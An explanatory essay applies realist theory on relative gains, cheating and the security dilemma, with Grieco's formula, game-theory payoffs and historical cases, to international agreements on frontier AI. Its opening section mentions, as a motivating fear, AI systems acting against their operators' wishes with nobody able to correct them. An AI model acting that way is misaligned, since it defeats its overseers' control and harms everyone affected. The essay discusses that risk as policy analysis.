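# Relative Gains and the Realist Case Against Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence

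## Anarchy, relative gains and cheating: the realist argument in outline

Realism is a school of thought in international relations which holds that states compete for power and security because no authority stands above them to keep the peace or enforce their promises. Realists accept that rival states often have common interests, but doubt that these are enough to produce agreements or sustain them. A government considering an agreement with a rival has to ask whether the rival will cheat, and whether even an honest rival will come out of the deal the stronger of the two.

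Both questions matter most when the agreement concerns a technology that could decide which state is more powerful. Many people in government and industry expect frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date, to be such a technology. Many also fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can correct them. This could harm every country, whoever built the systems. That fear motivates most proposals for international limits on AI development. The realist objection to such limits predates frontier AI by decades.

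### Anarchy, and two ways of counting a gain

Most modern realists start from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, the theory that anarchy and the distribution of power shape what states do more than ideology or leaders do. Anarchy here means only that no authority above states can enforce their promises, and it can coexist with long periods of order. A firm can sue a supplier that breaks a contract, but a state whose partner breaks a treaty has to rely on its own strength to protest, retaliate or look for allies. Waltz calls this condition self-help.

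In *Reckless States and Realism*, John Mearsheimer, a realist who disagrees with Waltz on other matters, reduces Waltz's theory to two assumptions: states are the key actors and have no higher authority above them, and their primary motive is to survive. From these Waltz deduces that states will care greatly about their place in the balance of power. Each will aim to be somewhat more powerful than its potential rivals, because this improves its chances of survival, though it doesn't guarantee it.

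Self-help changes what counts as a good bargain. Suppose an agreement would give state A a gain of 25 and state B a gain of 60, in arbitrary units. These are absolute gains, and judged by them both states should sign, since each does better than it would with no agreement. A state's relative gain is how much more or less it gets than its partner, which here is minus 35 for A and plus 35 for B. If A and B were firms in a country with courts and police, A might dislike the split but would have little reason to turn down 25. Between rivals under anarchy, A has to consider what B could do with the extra 35, which might include building warships. According to Waltz, insecure states ask which of them will gain more, so A may refuse a deal that would make it richer.

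### Two games

Game theory makes the fear of cheating more precise. Suppose two states must each decide whether to keep an agreement (cooperate) or break it (defect) before knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the state that receives it.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It defects while the other cooperates (temptation) | 5 | 3 |
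| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 2 |
| It cooperates while the other defects (exploited) | 0 | 1 |

The political scientist Kenneth Oye gives the usual version of the story behind the first game's name in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both get moderate sentences. Each suspect does better by talking whatever the other does, just as 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0 in the table. Both therefore talk and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by staying silent.

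The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can run after a passing rabbit and let the stag escape. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) applies the story to armaments. Trapping the stag stands for joint disarmament, and everyone chasing rabbits stands for an arms competition with a high risk of war. Joint cooperation is each player's first choice, so nobody wants to exploit the others, and a player defects only from fear that another will.

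Let *p* be one government's estimate of the probability that the other side will cooperate. In the stag hunt, cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so cooperation is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting 4*p* + 1, so no amount of trust makes cooperation the better choice in a single round. States in a stag hunt therefore need reassurance, while states in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to punish cheating or a change in the payoffs. Oye notes that a prisoner's dilemma can turn into a stag hunt when the gains from joint cooperation rise relative to the gains from exploitation. In the table, that would mean raising the 3 above the 5. Advocates of restraint on AI believe, in effect, that a shared catastrophic risk, a danger that would harm all parties whoever caused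 it, changes the payoffs in this way.

Jervis argues that fear of exploitation is the strongest force driving states apart. A hunter who will starve if he misses a meal is likely to go after the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. If the stag hunt's worst payoff falls from 1 to −7 and the others stay the same, the level of trust needed to make cooperation worthwhile rises from one half to nine tenths. Jervis illustrates the point with Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, behind the Channel, could wait until an aggressor had shown his intentions. Austria, with strong powers on every side, would by then have been in grave danger, so its leaders claimed a right to intervene in other states' internal affairs. British leaders rejected that claim. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb also concerned how much a state could withstand. Opponents of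 a crash programme thought the United States was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought such a lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

Some failures to agree do not fit any of these games. If even one side prefers joint defection to joint cooperation, there is no mutual gain to lose, a situation Oye calls deadlock. He repeats political scientist Harrison Wagner's warning to check for deadlock before asking why two states in conflict missed a common interest. This can be hard to check because governments do not always rank all the outcomes. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on rival railway schemes near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

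### The institutionalist answer and Grieco's reply

In the 1980s a group of scholars known as neoliberal institutionalists accepted the realists' premise of anarchy but argued that repeated dealings and institutions let states cooperate without a world government. The main figures were Robert Axelrod, who ran computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma for his book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), and Robert Keohane, whose *After Hegemony* appeared the same year.

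Their case rests on what they call the shadow of the future. Suppose that the prisoner's dilemma in the table repeats indefinitely, and that each state cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. Each state values a payoff one round away at a fraction *d* of the same payoff today. Keeping the agreement brings 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Cheating brings 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping the agreement is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when *d* is at least one half. This assumes that the victim notices the cheating at once. Monitoring matters because slower detection makes cheating more attractive. If the cheating goes unseen for one extra round, the cheater collects 5 twice, and *d* must be at least about 0.71 for keeping the agreement to be worth as much.

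Real threats of this kind can be informal. In *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, James Fearon gives the example of two powers that may leave each other's reconnaissance satellites alone because each knows it would lose its own if it shot one down. On this view, international institutions help by making dealings regular and providing information about who has kept to the terms.

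Oye is sympathetic to the argument but attaches conditions to it. One is that states expect to go on dealing with one another, which they nearly always do. A much more restrictive one is that no round greatly changes the payoffs of later rounds. Yearly military budgets roughly satisfy this condition, but a surprise attack does not where attackers have the advantage, because it changes the options open to both sides afterwards. A government contemplating such an attack is close to playing a single round. Reciprocity also requires that each side can tell when the other has defected, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on what would count as a breach of détente, their relaxation of tensions in the 1970s. Reciprocating is also difficult because arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even in response to a rival's restraint.

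Keohane hoped to show from the realists' own assumptions that their "pessimism about welfare-increasing cooperation is exaggerated". Joseph Grieco, who quotes the phrase in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), replied that the institutionalists had misunderstood what realists mean by anarchy. They took it to mean a lack of enforcement, which made cheating the only obstacle to cooperation, and they proposed a remedy for cheating. To realists, anarchy also means that nobody will protect a state from a partner that has grown stronger through their cooperation. States therefore hesitate to cooperate "even when they share common interests", Grieco wrote. He could point to Arthur Stein, an institutionalist, who acknowledged that his theory assumed states consider only their own returns.

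The partner's larger gain is thus a second obstacle to cooperation, and inspectors cannot remove it. Even with perfect monitoring and complete honesty, A gets 25 and B gets 60. How much this should trouble A depends on the weight it puts on the gap, which Grieco expressed as a coefficient in a formula. If that weight is large enough, A prefers no agreement, and the result is a deadlock that more trust would not resolve.

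This is a strong reply to the claim that monitoring is sufficient, but it does not show that unequal agreements must fail. If the gains are transferable, B could give up 17.5 of its 60 and leave each side with 42.5. The two would still have to agree on the division, and Fearon argues that a long shadow of the future makes this harder, because the longer an agreement will last, the more a state can gain by holding out for better terms.

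### The security dilemma and the division among realists

Besides cheating and relative gains, Jervis describes a third source of trouble, the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another less secure. It can arise even between states that want nothing from each other. Bars on a house's windows threaten only burglars, but the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping lanes also threatened any country with a coast, colonies or overseas trade. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw an offensive weapon aimed at them. Jervis thinks they were half right but overlooked how long German trade had been vulnerable to the British fleet. Good intentions don't remove the dilemma, partly because leaders cannot bind their successors, and a rival that is content today may have other ambitions in ten years.

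Realists disagree over how severe the dilemma is. Mearsheimer, the leading offensive realist, argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that no state can be certain of another's intentions or know in advance how much power will be enough. He concludes that a great power's safest course is to become the strongest and to take any advantage it can get without unacceptable losses. Defensive realists, among them Jervis and Charles Glaser, think this course often makes a state less secure by frightening others into arming.

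In Jervis's account, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence has the advantage over attack and whether others can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Geography and technology influence both. Where defence is strong and visibly different from attack, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours. Glaser's "Realists as Optimists" (1994) goes further and treats cooperation as a form of self-help, because an arms race is dangerous and a state that accepts limits on its weapons can show a rival that it does not mean to attack. The two camps share their premises, so being a realist does not by itself determine what a person should think about a treaty on AI. Much depends on whether AI favours the attacker and whether one government can see what another is building it for.

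### Four kinds of agreement on AI

AI agreements differ greatly in how much they expose a state to these dangers. An agreement to report incidents requires the least. Each government promises to warn others when an AI system has caused, or nearly caused, harm that could cross a border. The warning may embarrass the government that sends it or reveal a technical detail, but it does not change that government's AI programme.

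Shared testing and safety research means pooling methods for finding and correcting dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The main worry is leakage, since knowledge of how to control a system may help a rival build a better one. Rules on military use restrict what armed forces do with AI. A promise that a human will make any decision to launch nuclear weapons, for example, leaves each side free to keep improving the technology.

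Limits on development restrict the systems themselves and are the nearest counterpart to the Cold War nuclear treaties. They might cap the compute (chips and processing power) a developer may use to train a system, forbid certain capabilities, or halt training above some level.

The realist case against limits on AI development starts from the possibility that frontier AI will decide military and economic strength. If it does, a state that forgoes it gives up security, and under anarchy nobody will make good the loss. Any limit also favours one side, since a cap at today's level preserves the leader's advantage and a cap that lets the follower catch up destroys it. Money is poor compensation for lost power. Cheating would be hard to detect, because training takes place inside buildings, on chips that also have ordinary commercial uses. A state that secretly continued while its rival stopped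 might gain a lead large enough to change all later competition, and the retaliation on which the institutionalist solution depends would come too late. A government would therefore need to be nearly certain of its rival's conduct before it stopped, and it will rarely have that certainty. It keeps building, and its rival sees this and does the same, though both may sincerely prefer a world in which neither did. An offensive realist would doubt even that preference, at least in the state that expects to win.

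## How a state weighs its rival's gain

Whether state A should accept 25 when its rival B gets 60 depends on how much A minds the 35 between them. Grieco gave this a number, the sensitivity coefficient *k*, and put it into a formula for what an agreement is worth to a state:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is the state's own payoff, *W* is its partner's, and *U* is the value the state places on the agreement after taking the gap between the two payoffs into account. When *k* is zero, only the state's absolute gain counts, as the institutionalists assumed. When *k* is 1, each unit by which the partner comes out ahead cancels one unit of the state's own gain.

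For A the agreement is worth 25 − 35*k*. If no agreement is worth zero, A accepts when *k* is below 25/35, or about 0.71. At a *k* of 0.5 the deal is worth 7.5 to A, but at a *k* of 1 it is worth −10, so A rejects it even though it would gain 25 in absolute terms. B values the deal at 60 + 35*k*, so the more B cares about its relative position, the more it wants the agreement.

The formula implies that a state will accept any deal in which its partner gains less than 1 + 1/*k* times as much as it does. A state with a *k* of 0.5 would accept a division of almost three to one. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites a passage in which Waltz used a division of two to one as his example of a gain that should worry an insecure state. Under Grieco's formula, a state refuses that division only if its *k* is above 1, meaning that it minds a unit of its rival's lead more than it values a unit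 of its own gain. That is a high degree of fear, though perhaps not unusual between great powers.

### What moves the coefficient

Grieco compared *k* to the "defence coefficient" in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's new weapons. Both reflect fear of the other side and vary from one relationship to another. According to Knowt's *Anarchy and Cooperation Among Nations*, a set of unsigned study notes on Grieco's 1990 book, *k* rises when a state is in relative decline or when its partner can easily turn gains into military force, and falls between long-standing allies who face a common enemy. Institutionalists would set *k* at or near zero in a much wider range of cases. Keohane expected relative gains to obstruct cooperation only where states compete for things like status, which one state can have more of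 only if others have less.

Grieco thought that even friendly states can worry about how gains are divided. Norway and Sweden were a standard example of two countries certain never to fight each other, yet Norway opposed Scandinavian trade cooperation through the 1950s and much of the 1960s. By his account, Norway accepted cooperation as it grew less worried about getting a satisfactory share of the gains. Sweden also offered most of the money for a Nordic development bank that would mainly fund Norwegian industrial projects.

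The formula shows why such payments can be small. If B gives A an amount *t* out of its 60, A's payoff rises by *t* and the gap shrinks by 2*t*. A accepts once *t* exceeds about 3.3 if *k* is 1, or 9 if *k* is 2. Only a state that cared about nothing except the gap would insist on the 17.5 that equalises the shares.

### How k changes the two games

So far A has worried about the gains of a partner that keeps the agreement. The coefficient *k* also affects the temptation to cheat and the fear of being cheated, even when the agreement divides its gains equally. The two derivations below are this report's own illustrations. They apply Grieco's formula to the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, using the payoffs from the first section and assuming that both states have the same *k*.

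In the stag hunt, the two states receive equal payoffs under joint cooperation (4 each) and joint defection (2 each), so *k* does not change these values. If one state defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 3 and its victim gets 1. Weighting this gap of 2 by *k*, the defector values the outcome at 3 + 2*k* and the victim values it at 1 − 2*k*. Once *k* exceeds 0.5, 3 + 2*k* is greater than 4, so each state would rather exploit its partner than cooperate with it, and the payoffs are ordered as in a prisoner's dilemma. At a *k* of 0.6, for example, they are 4.2, 4, 2 and −0.2.

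A smaller *k* also makes cooperation harder. If *p* is again the probability that the other side will cooperate, cooperating is worth 4*p* + (1 − 2*k*)(1 − *p*) on average and defecting is worth (3 + 2*k*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* = 0.5 + *k*. A government with a *k* of 0.25 therefore needs to be 75 per cent sure that its partner will cooperate, compared with 50 per cent when *k* is zero.

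This result depends on the starting payoffs. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) accepts that, between two states, the pursuit of relative gains is an important reason to treat anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma, but finds that it matters much less if the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. In the stag hunt above, a state prefers exploitation only if *k* exceeds 0.5, which is the difference between the payoffs from joint cooperation and exploitation (4 − 3) divided by the gap that exploitation opens between the states (3 − 1). If joint cooperation were worth 9 instead of 4, *k* would have to exceed 3. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

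In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the exploiter gets 5 and its victim 0, so a cheater values its first round at 5 + 5*k*. The rest of the calculation stands as before, with *d* the weight on the next round and any defection ending cooperation for good. Keeping the agreement is still worth 3/(1 − *d*), while cheating is now worth 5 + 5*k* + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that the agreement holds when

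*d* ≥ (2 + 5*k*)/(4 + 5*k*)

The required *d* is 0.5 when *k* is zero, as in the standard case, and 7/9, or about 0.78, when *k* is 1. If a cheater with a *k* of 1 goes undetected for one extra round, the required *d* rises to about 0.88.

| *k* | Value to A of the 25-to-60 deal | Trust needed in the stag hunt | Weight on the next round needed in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
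| 0.25 | 16.25 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1 | −10 | no level is enough | 0.78 |

The last column never reaches 1, however large *k* becomes, so two states that care a great deal about relative gains can still keep an agreement with equal payoffs if they value the future enough and catch violations quickly. Busch and Reinhardt (1993), in *Nice Strategies in a World of Relative Gains*, reran Axelrod's computer tournament with payoffs that reflected relative gains, varying both those payoffs and the mix of competing strategies. Cooperation could emerge even when concern for relative gains was strong, provided enough strategies retaliated against defection. They concluded that the realist critique was overstated. Their finding is about cheating, however, and does not cover agreements that both states keep but that benefit one more than the other.

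In the formula, being ahead raises a state's utility as much as being behind lowers it. Both derivations also depend on this feature, which fits awkwardly with Grieco's own description of states. Joanne Gowa, reviewing Axelrod's book in 1986, suggested that a state might seek to widen the gap between its payoffs and another's. Grieco answered that some states may do this, but that realists claim that all states fear a gap will favour others. He called them "defensive positionalists".

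Taken literally, this means *k* should apply only when the partner is ahead. The 25-to-60 case is unaffected, since A is behind. But in the stag hunt the defector's payoff stays at 3, below the 4 from joint cooperation, so the game remains a stag hunt at every value of *k*. Only the victim's payoff falls, which raises the required trust to two thirds when *k* is 0.5 and three quarters when *k* is 1. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma the required *d* stays at one half. A purely defensive state has more to fear from its partner but gains nothing extra by cheating. The harsher results in the table describe a state that wants to be ahead for its own sake or, like Mearsheimer's great powers, because it thinks being ahead is the only reliable protection.

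### The amended prisoner's dilemma

In a second 1988 article, published in the *Journal of Politics*, Grieco combined the two obstacles to cooperation, cheating and unequal gains, in what he called an amended prisoner's dilemma. States in this game judge their payoffs by the formula, not by absolute gains alone. The game may remain a prisoner's dilemma, but if *k* is high enough, or the gap in the partner's favour large enough, the state prefers no agreement and the game becomes what Grieco called "amended deadlock".

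Equal payoffs cannot produce this result, because the formula changes a payoff only when there is a gap. Suppose joint cooperation gives A 3 and B 4, while the other payoffs stay the same. A values cooperation at 3 − *k*. When *k* is above 2, this is less than the 1 it gets when both defect, so A is in deadlock. B values cooperation at 4 + *k* and remains in a prisoner's dilemma. B may then offer inspectors and guarantees in good faith and take A's refusal as evidence that A means to cheat, even though only better terms would change A's answer.

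### Lieshout's objections

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, accepted the realist premises but thought Grieco had drawn too pessimistic a conclusion from them. Grieco's verbal rule, which he gave alongside a formula, was that a state will stay out of an arrangement, leave it, or sharply limit its commitment if it expects its partners to gain relatively more. Lieshout first objected that this rule covers only the gap the agreement would create and leaves out what happens without an agreement. A state facing destruction by a powerful enemy may resent how much its ally will gain from an alliance, but it will still sign. He also cited the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver may swerve even though this gives the other the better outcome, because if neither swerves, they crash. The rule also fails in the opposite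 case, since a state that would gain more than its partner will still refuse if it prefers things as they are.

The remedy is to apply the formula to both outcomes and compare the results. Suppose an enemy will destroy A if A stays alone, a loss of 100, while B would be unharmed. No agreement is then worth −100 − 100*k* to A, because A would lose 100 and also fall 100 behind B. The alliance, worth 25 − 35*k*, is better at every value of *k*, and A's concern for its relative position is a further reason to sign. The case is harder when a loss would fall on both partners alike, because it need not change the gap between them.

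Lieshout also objected that the formula contradicts the rule. Under Grieco's rule, A refuses a gain of 25 if B would gain 60. But with a *k* of 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so A accepts. The contradiction is sharper when the gap is small. If A gained 25 and B gained 26, A would still refuse under the rule, but under the formula A would refuse only if *k* exceeded 25. Grieco introduced *k* to show how hard cooperation is, but when *k* is small, the formula makes cooperation easier than his rule does.

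The formula seems to be an adequate expression of realism, and a better one than the rule, although Lieshout concluded that it could not be. The rule amounts to the formula with an enormous *k*, and few realists would say that a state should forgo 25 because its partner will get 26. A positive *k* still makes cooperation harder than it would be for a state that cared only about absolute gains, which is all that Grieco needed to show against the institutionalists. Lieshout records in his notes that Grieco softened both claims in his 1990 book. Grieco now applied the rule to gaps that "substantially favor partners". In 1988 he had held that *k* was above zero even between allies, but he now held that it was above zero in virtually all relationships, with an exception for allies under clear and immediate threat.

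Lieshout's replacement does not depart very far from the original either. He gave a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to a state's own payoff and the remaining weight, 1 − λ, to the difference between its payoff and its partner's. Leaving aside his allowance for uncertainty and later consequences, this ranks agreements exactly as Grieco's formula does when *k* equals (1 − λ)/λ. In the 25-to-60 case, A accepts if λ is above 35/60, which is equivalent to *k* being below about 0.71. His real additions are the comparison with having no agreement and the claim that states mind gaps more when they are close to each other and nearly equal in power.

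The formula survives these objections if it includes the outcome without an agreement, but neither writer provided a way to measure *k*. Anyone can therefore explain a decision afterwards by supposing that *k* was large if the government refused and small if it accepted. The formula is informative only if the conditions that raise *k* can be identified before a government decides.

### Why k cannot be infinite

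A state at the far end of the scale cares only about the gap between itself and its rival. If both states are like this, whatever improves A's position worsens B's by the same amount, and the game is zero-sum. Realists sometimes write as if great-power politics were nearly zero-sum. Fearon pointed out in 2018 that a purely zero-sum world could not be tragic, because states that failed to cooperate would not be missing any outcome better for both. An arms race in such a world might endanger the losing side, but its rival would gain exactly as much as it lost.

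In the tragic version of realism, states that want only to be safe end up in a competition that harms them all. This version therefore needs *k* to be finite, because then the states have something to lose by competing. If A and B have the same *k*, adding their valuations of the 25-to-60 deal cancels the two gap terms and leaves a total of 85, as if neither cared about relative gains. If they can split the 85 equally, each values its half at 42.5 whatever *k* is. A realist who says that A and B are trapped accepts that this better outcome exists.

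## When relative gains matter and when they do not

Grieco's formula measures how much a state minds its partner's lead but doesn't explain why. Robert Powell, a political scientist at Berkeley, offered an explanation in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991). He traced the quarrel between realists and institutionalists to the constraints that states face, particularly the cost of using force. Other scholars had traced it to different assumptions about what states want.

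Economists explain the behavior of firms in much the same way. They assume that a monopolist and a firm in a competitive market both want the largest profit, and they attribute the large differences in how the two behave to the market. The political scientist Steven Miller draws this comparison in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025) to explain Powell's complaint that realists and institutionalists kept changing the aims they assigned to states, when they could have kept the aims fixed and changed the circumstances.

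### Gains that can become force

In Powell's model, two states decide how far to open their trade to each other, and either may then attack. Each cares only about its own absolute gain, so its payoffs contain no *k*. But the state that has earned more from trade is stronger if they fight, and it can use that strength at the other's expense. A state considering a trade agreement therefore has to think about what its partner could do with the proceeds.

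If the losses from war would be large enough, no lead gained through trade makes an attack worthwhile. The states can then accept unequal gains, provided they can deter cheating, as institutionalists expect. If the losses would be small, an agreement that favours one state gives it the means to attack the other, so the other will refuse, as realists expect. Varying the losses from war in a single model thus reproduces much of the disagreement between the two theories.

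The possibility of attack also weakens the institutionalists' remedy for cheating, as Oye had recognised. Miller, drawing on a review article by Powell (1994), points out that a prisoner's dilemma stops being one if one player can eliminate the other.

A simplified example shows how the cost of war can determine whether a relative gain leads to an attack. Suppose that A and B each hold half of a disputed territory worth 100, and that each would have an even chance of winning all of it in a war. B would expect 50 from a war, less the cost of fighting, so it has no reason to attack. Now suppose that a deal with A raises B's chance of winning to 0.6, which makes a war worth 60 to B before costs. If war costs B 5, it expects 55 and attacks, but if war costs 15, it expects 45 and keeps the 50 it has. B attacks only if war costs it less than 10, the amount by which the deal raised its expected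 winnings.

A has to weigh this danger against its direct gain from the deal. Suppose the deal is the familiar one that gives A 25 and B 60, in the same units as the prize, and war costs both sides the same. If war costs 15, B does not attack, so A keeps its half of the prize and adds 25, and the gap of 35 does it no harm. If war costs 5, B attacks. A then has a 0.4 chance of winning, so after subtracting the cost of war it can expect 35 instead of the 50 it held before. It loses 15 but gains 25 from the deal, so it should still sign. At this war cost, the deal is bad for A only if it raises B's chance of winning above 0.7.

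| B's chance of winning after the deal | Cost of war to each side | Does B attack? | Value of the deal to A | *k* that would give the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15 | No | 25 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 5 | Yes | 10 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 5 | Yes | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 5 | Yes | −10 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 35 | No | 25 | 0 |

The last column expresses A's position in Grieco's terms. In every row A cares only about its own payoff, yet an observer would infer from its decisions that its *k* ranged from zero to 1. This helps with the problem of measuring *k*, because an outsider can try to estimate the chance of winning and the cost of fighting before a government decides, though such estimates are often badly wrong.

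The losses from war can also change. A gain that let B destroy A's forces before A could use them would raise B's chance of winning and reduce B's losses. By contrast, nuclear weapons that survive a first strike make war so destructive that quite large gaps in other kinds of power may not matter.

### What bargaining changes

The example ignores that A and B can negotiate. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe how scholars have come to see war as a bargaining failure that leaves everyone worse off than some agreement they could have reached without fighting. If each side loses 5 by fighting, B ends up with 55 and A with 35. Any peaceful division that gives B between 55 and 65 is better than war for at least one side and no worse for the other. A would probably accept a division in this range, and so give up between 5 and 15.

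Powell worked out this kind of bargaining in *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996). Two states take turns proposing a division of territory, and the other can accept, make a counter-offer, or attack. If *p* is a state's chance of winning, *c* its cost of fighting and *q* the share it already holds, a risk-neutral state prefers war to its present share only when *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. The bargaining never ends in war if each state knows the other's payoffs, but it can when each is unsure how willing the other is to fight.

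So a rival's relative gain will often lead to worse terms for the other side without a war. This should not reassure a realist very much, because a state can lose territory or influence that way too. If B expects to keep growing, A also has reason to doubt that a concession will settle the matter, since B can demand more later and nobody can hold it to its promise. Powell's 1996 model does not cover this case because it holds the distribution of power fixed, a limitation he acknowledged.

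The model does show that the starting point matters. Scholars had long disagreed about whether peace is safer when power is evenly balanced or when one state is far ahead. Powell found that war was least likely when each state's share of the benefits matched its share of power, whether the shares were even or not. Suppose A and B each hold half of a prize worth 100, but B has only a 0.4 chance of winning a war. If fighting would reduce A's payoff by 5, A can expect 55 from attacking and holds 50, so it has a reason to fight. A deal that favours B and raises its chance of winning to 0.5 removes that reason. A loses its leverage and may well resent the deal, but war between them becomes less likely.

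### Snidal's third state

Powell considers only two states. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal examines larger groups and finds that the effect of relative gains is strong between two states but weakens as others join.

States at the far end of Grieco's scale would care only about how they stand compared with others. If there are only two such states and they make an agreement that brings each of them 3, neither gains on the other, so the agreement is worthless to both. If there is also a third state outside the agreement, the two that signed remain level with each other but each moves 3 ahead of the third. The agreement is then worth having, though neither state's attitude has changed.

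One way to generalise this is to subtract the average gain of all other states from a state's own gain. The table shows the result for two agreements, assuming states outside each agreement gain nothing.

| Number of states | Each signatory's relative gain when two states gain 3 each | A's relative gain when A gets 25 and B gets 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −35 |
| 3 | 1.5 | −5 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 |
| 11 | 2.7 | 19 |

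With four states, A should accept the 25-to-60 deal even if it cares only about relative position, because it gains more against the other two states than it loses to B. As the number of states grows, the figures approach 3 and 25, the absolute gains, so a state that cares only about its relative position in a large group acts much like one that cares only about its own gains.

Refusing a deal can also be dangerous. Suppose there are three states, and B offers the same terms to C after A turns them down. A then gains nothing while its rivals gain 60 and 25, so it falls behind by an average of 42.5. If it had signed, it would have fallen behind by an average of only 5. The concern for relative position that prevented agreement between two states now gives A a reason to sign. However, this logic favours agreements that leave somebody out. If all three states gained 3 from a single treaty, none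 would move ahead of the others, and states that cared purely about relative gains would sign only for fear of being excluded.

The averages weight every rival equally, but great powers seldom worry about all their rivals equally. Let *w* be the share of A's concern that falls on B, with the rest falling on states that gain nothing from the deal. A's relative gain is then 25 − 60*w*, so A refuses if B accounts for more than about 42 per cent of its concern. If B is the only state A fears, adding a hundred small countries does not change A's decision. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains may still affect the pattern of cooperation where a small number of states are the most central, but he thought they could not save the realist critique as a general claim about international politics.

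A larger number of states does not make the world safer in other respects either. Gallop (2016), in *More dangerous than dyads*, found that three bargaining states can go to war even when each is fully informed and can keep its promises, conditions that would rule out war between two. A simple case suggests how. If three states divide 100, the two with the smallest shares hold at most two thirds of it between them. If those two were certain to defeat the third and the war cost them less than 33 in total, they would do better to take everything and share it, whatever the original division.

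### The exchange of 1993

Grieco answered both critics in the *American Political Science Review* in 1993, and they replied in the same issue. He objected to Snidal's assumptions. He called Powell's model constructive but said it left out other important reasons for a state to be sensitive to relative gains.

His own Scandinavian case suggests what he had in mind. Nobody expected Norway and Sweden to fight, so in Powell's model Norway should not have minded a larger Swedish gain, yet it held out for years. A defender of Powell can reply that a state may hold out for better terms because it wants more for itself, without fearing its partner. The case cannot show which account is right, because Norway's conduct fits both.

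Grieco and colleagues narrowed the dispute. Snidal had already accepted the realist argument for the case of two states, and he now offered a further proof that the effect of relative gains weakens as the number of states grows, designed to avoid the assumptions that had troubled Grieco. Powell discussed the merits of alternative assumptions about preferences and constraints. Snidal and Powell both described their work as part of a theory that draws on realism and institutionalism and pays close attention to context. The source of states' concern with relative gains remained in dispute, and Grieco did not accept that Powell's model had captured all of it.

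### Trading with a rival

Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, tested these ideas on two historical cases of trade between rivals, Britain's with Germany before the First World War and America's with Japan before the Second. He concluded that relative economic gains do not matter very much when there are several great powers.

One of his reasons resembles Snidal's. When alliances can shift, cutting trade with one country is unlikely to make a state much safer, since its most dangerous enemy in a few years may be a different country. Liberman also expected only small gaps in the gains from trade between the countries that threaten each other most. And a government has to consider how much economic conflict will make the other side more dangerous. The American oil embargo of 1941, for example, was followed within months by Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor.

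Liberman also criticised earlier studies for confusing two motives. A government that protects its industries against a competing country may fear that country's future military power, or it may only want the jobs and profits for its own country. The policy looks like a concern for relative gains in either case, but only the first motive fits Grieco's theory.

Liberman's evidence supports cooperation less than it may seem to. Britain and the United States each ended up at war with the country they had traded with, so a realist could accept all his findings and call both policies mistakes. He shows that governments did not give relative gains much weight, which counts against realism as a description of what states do, but this does not settle whether they should have given them more. His forecast that security fears would not hinder economic cooperation after the Cold War also assumed that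 there would be several great powers, and it is hard to reconcile with American controls on the sale of advanced chips to China.

States sometimes keep trading with an enemy after war begins. The MIT Security Studies Program's *The Paradox of Wartime Commerce* describes how Britain at first let its firms export cotton, jute and steel to Germany when war broke out in 1914. The British expected a short war and thought Germany would need too long to turn the materials into military strength. By this reasoning, a state can safely let its enemy profit from trade if turning the profits into weapons will take longer than the war will last. That depends on predicting the length of the war correctly, and this one lasted more than four years.

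*Trade in War* extends this rule to account for the revenue a state would lose by ending trade. A state should stop trading a product only if the enemy can quickly convert its gains into military strength and the state can do without the income. If the income is vital to its long-term security, the state keeps trading even though the enemy benefits on the battlefield.

It also matters how much of its gains a rival chooses to turn into military power. *Rivalries war and trade* cites a 2022 theoretical result by Garfinkel and colleagues that countries may prefer to trade even with a possible future enemy. A country much larger than its rival is less likely to prefer trade, because the smaller country tends to put more of its gains into improving its relative military power. The same gain can therefore be more dangerous when it goes to a weaker rival, which has more catching up to do.

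### Assumptions and findings

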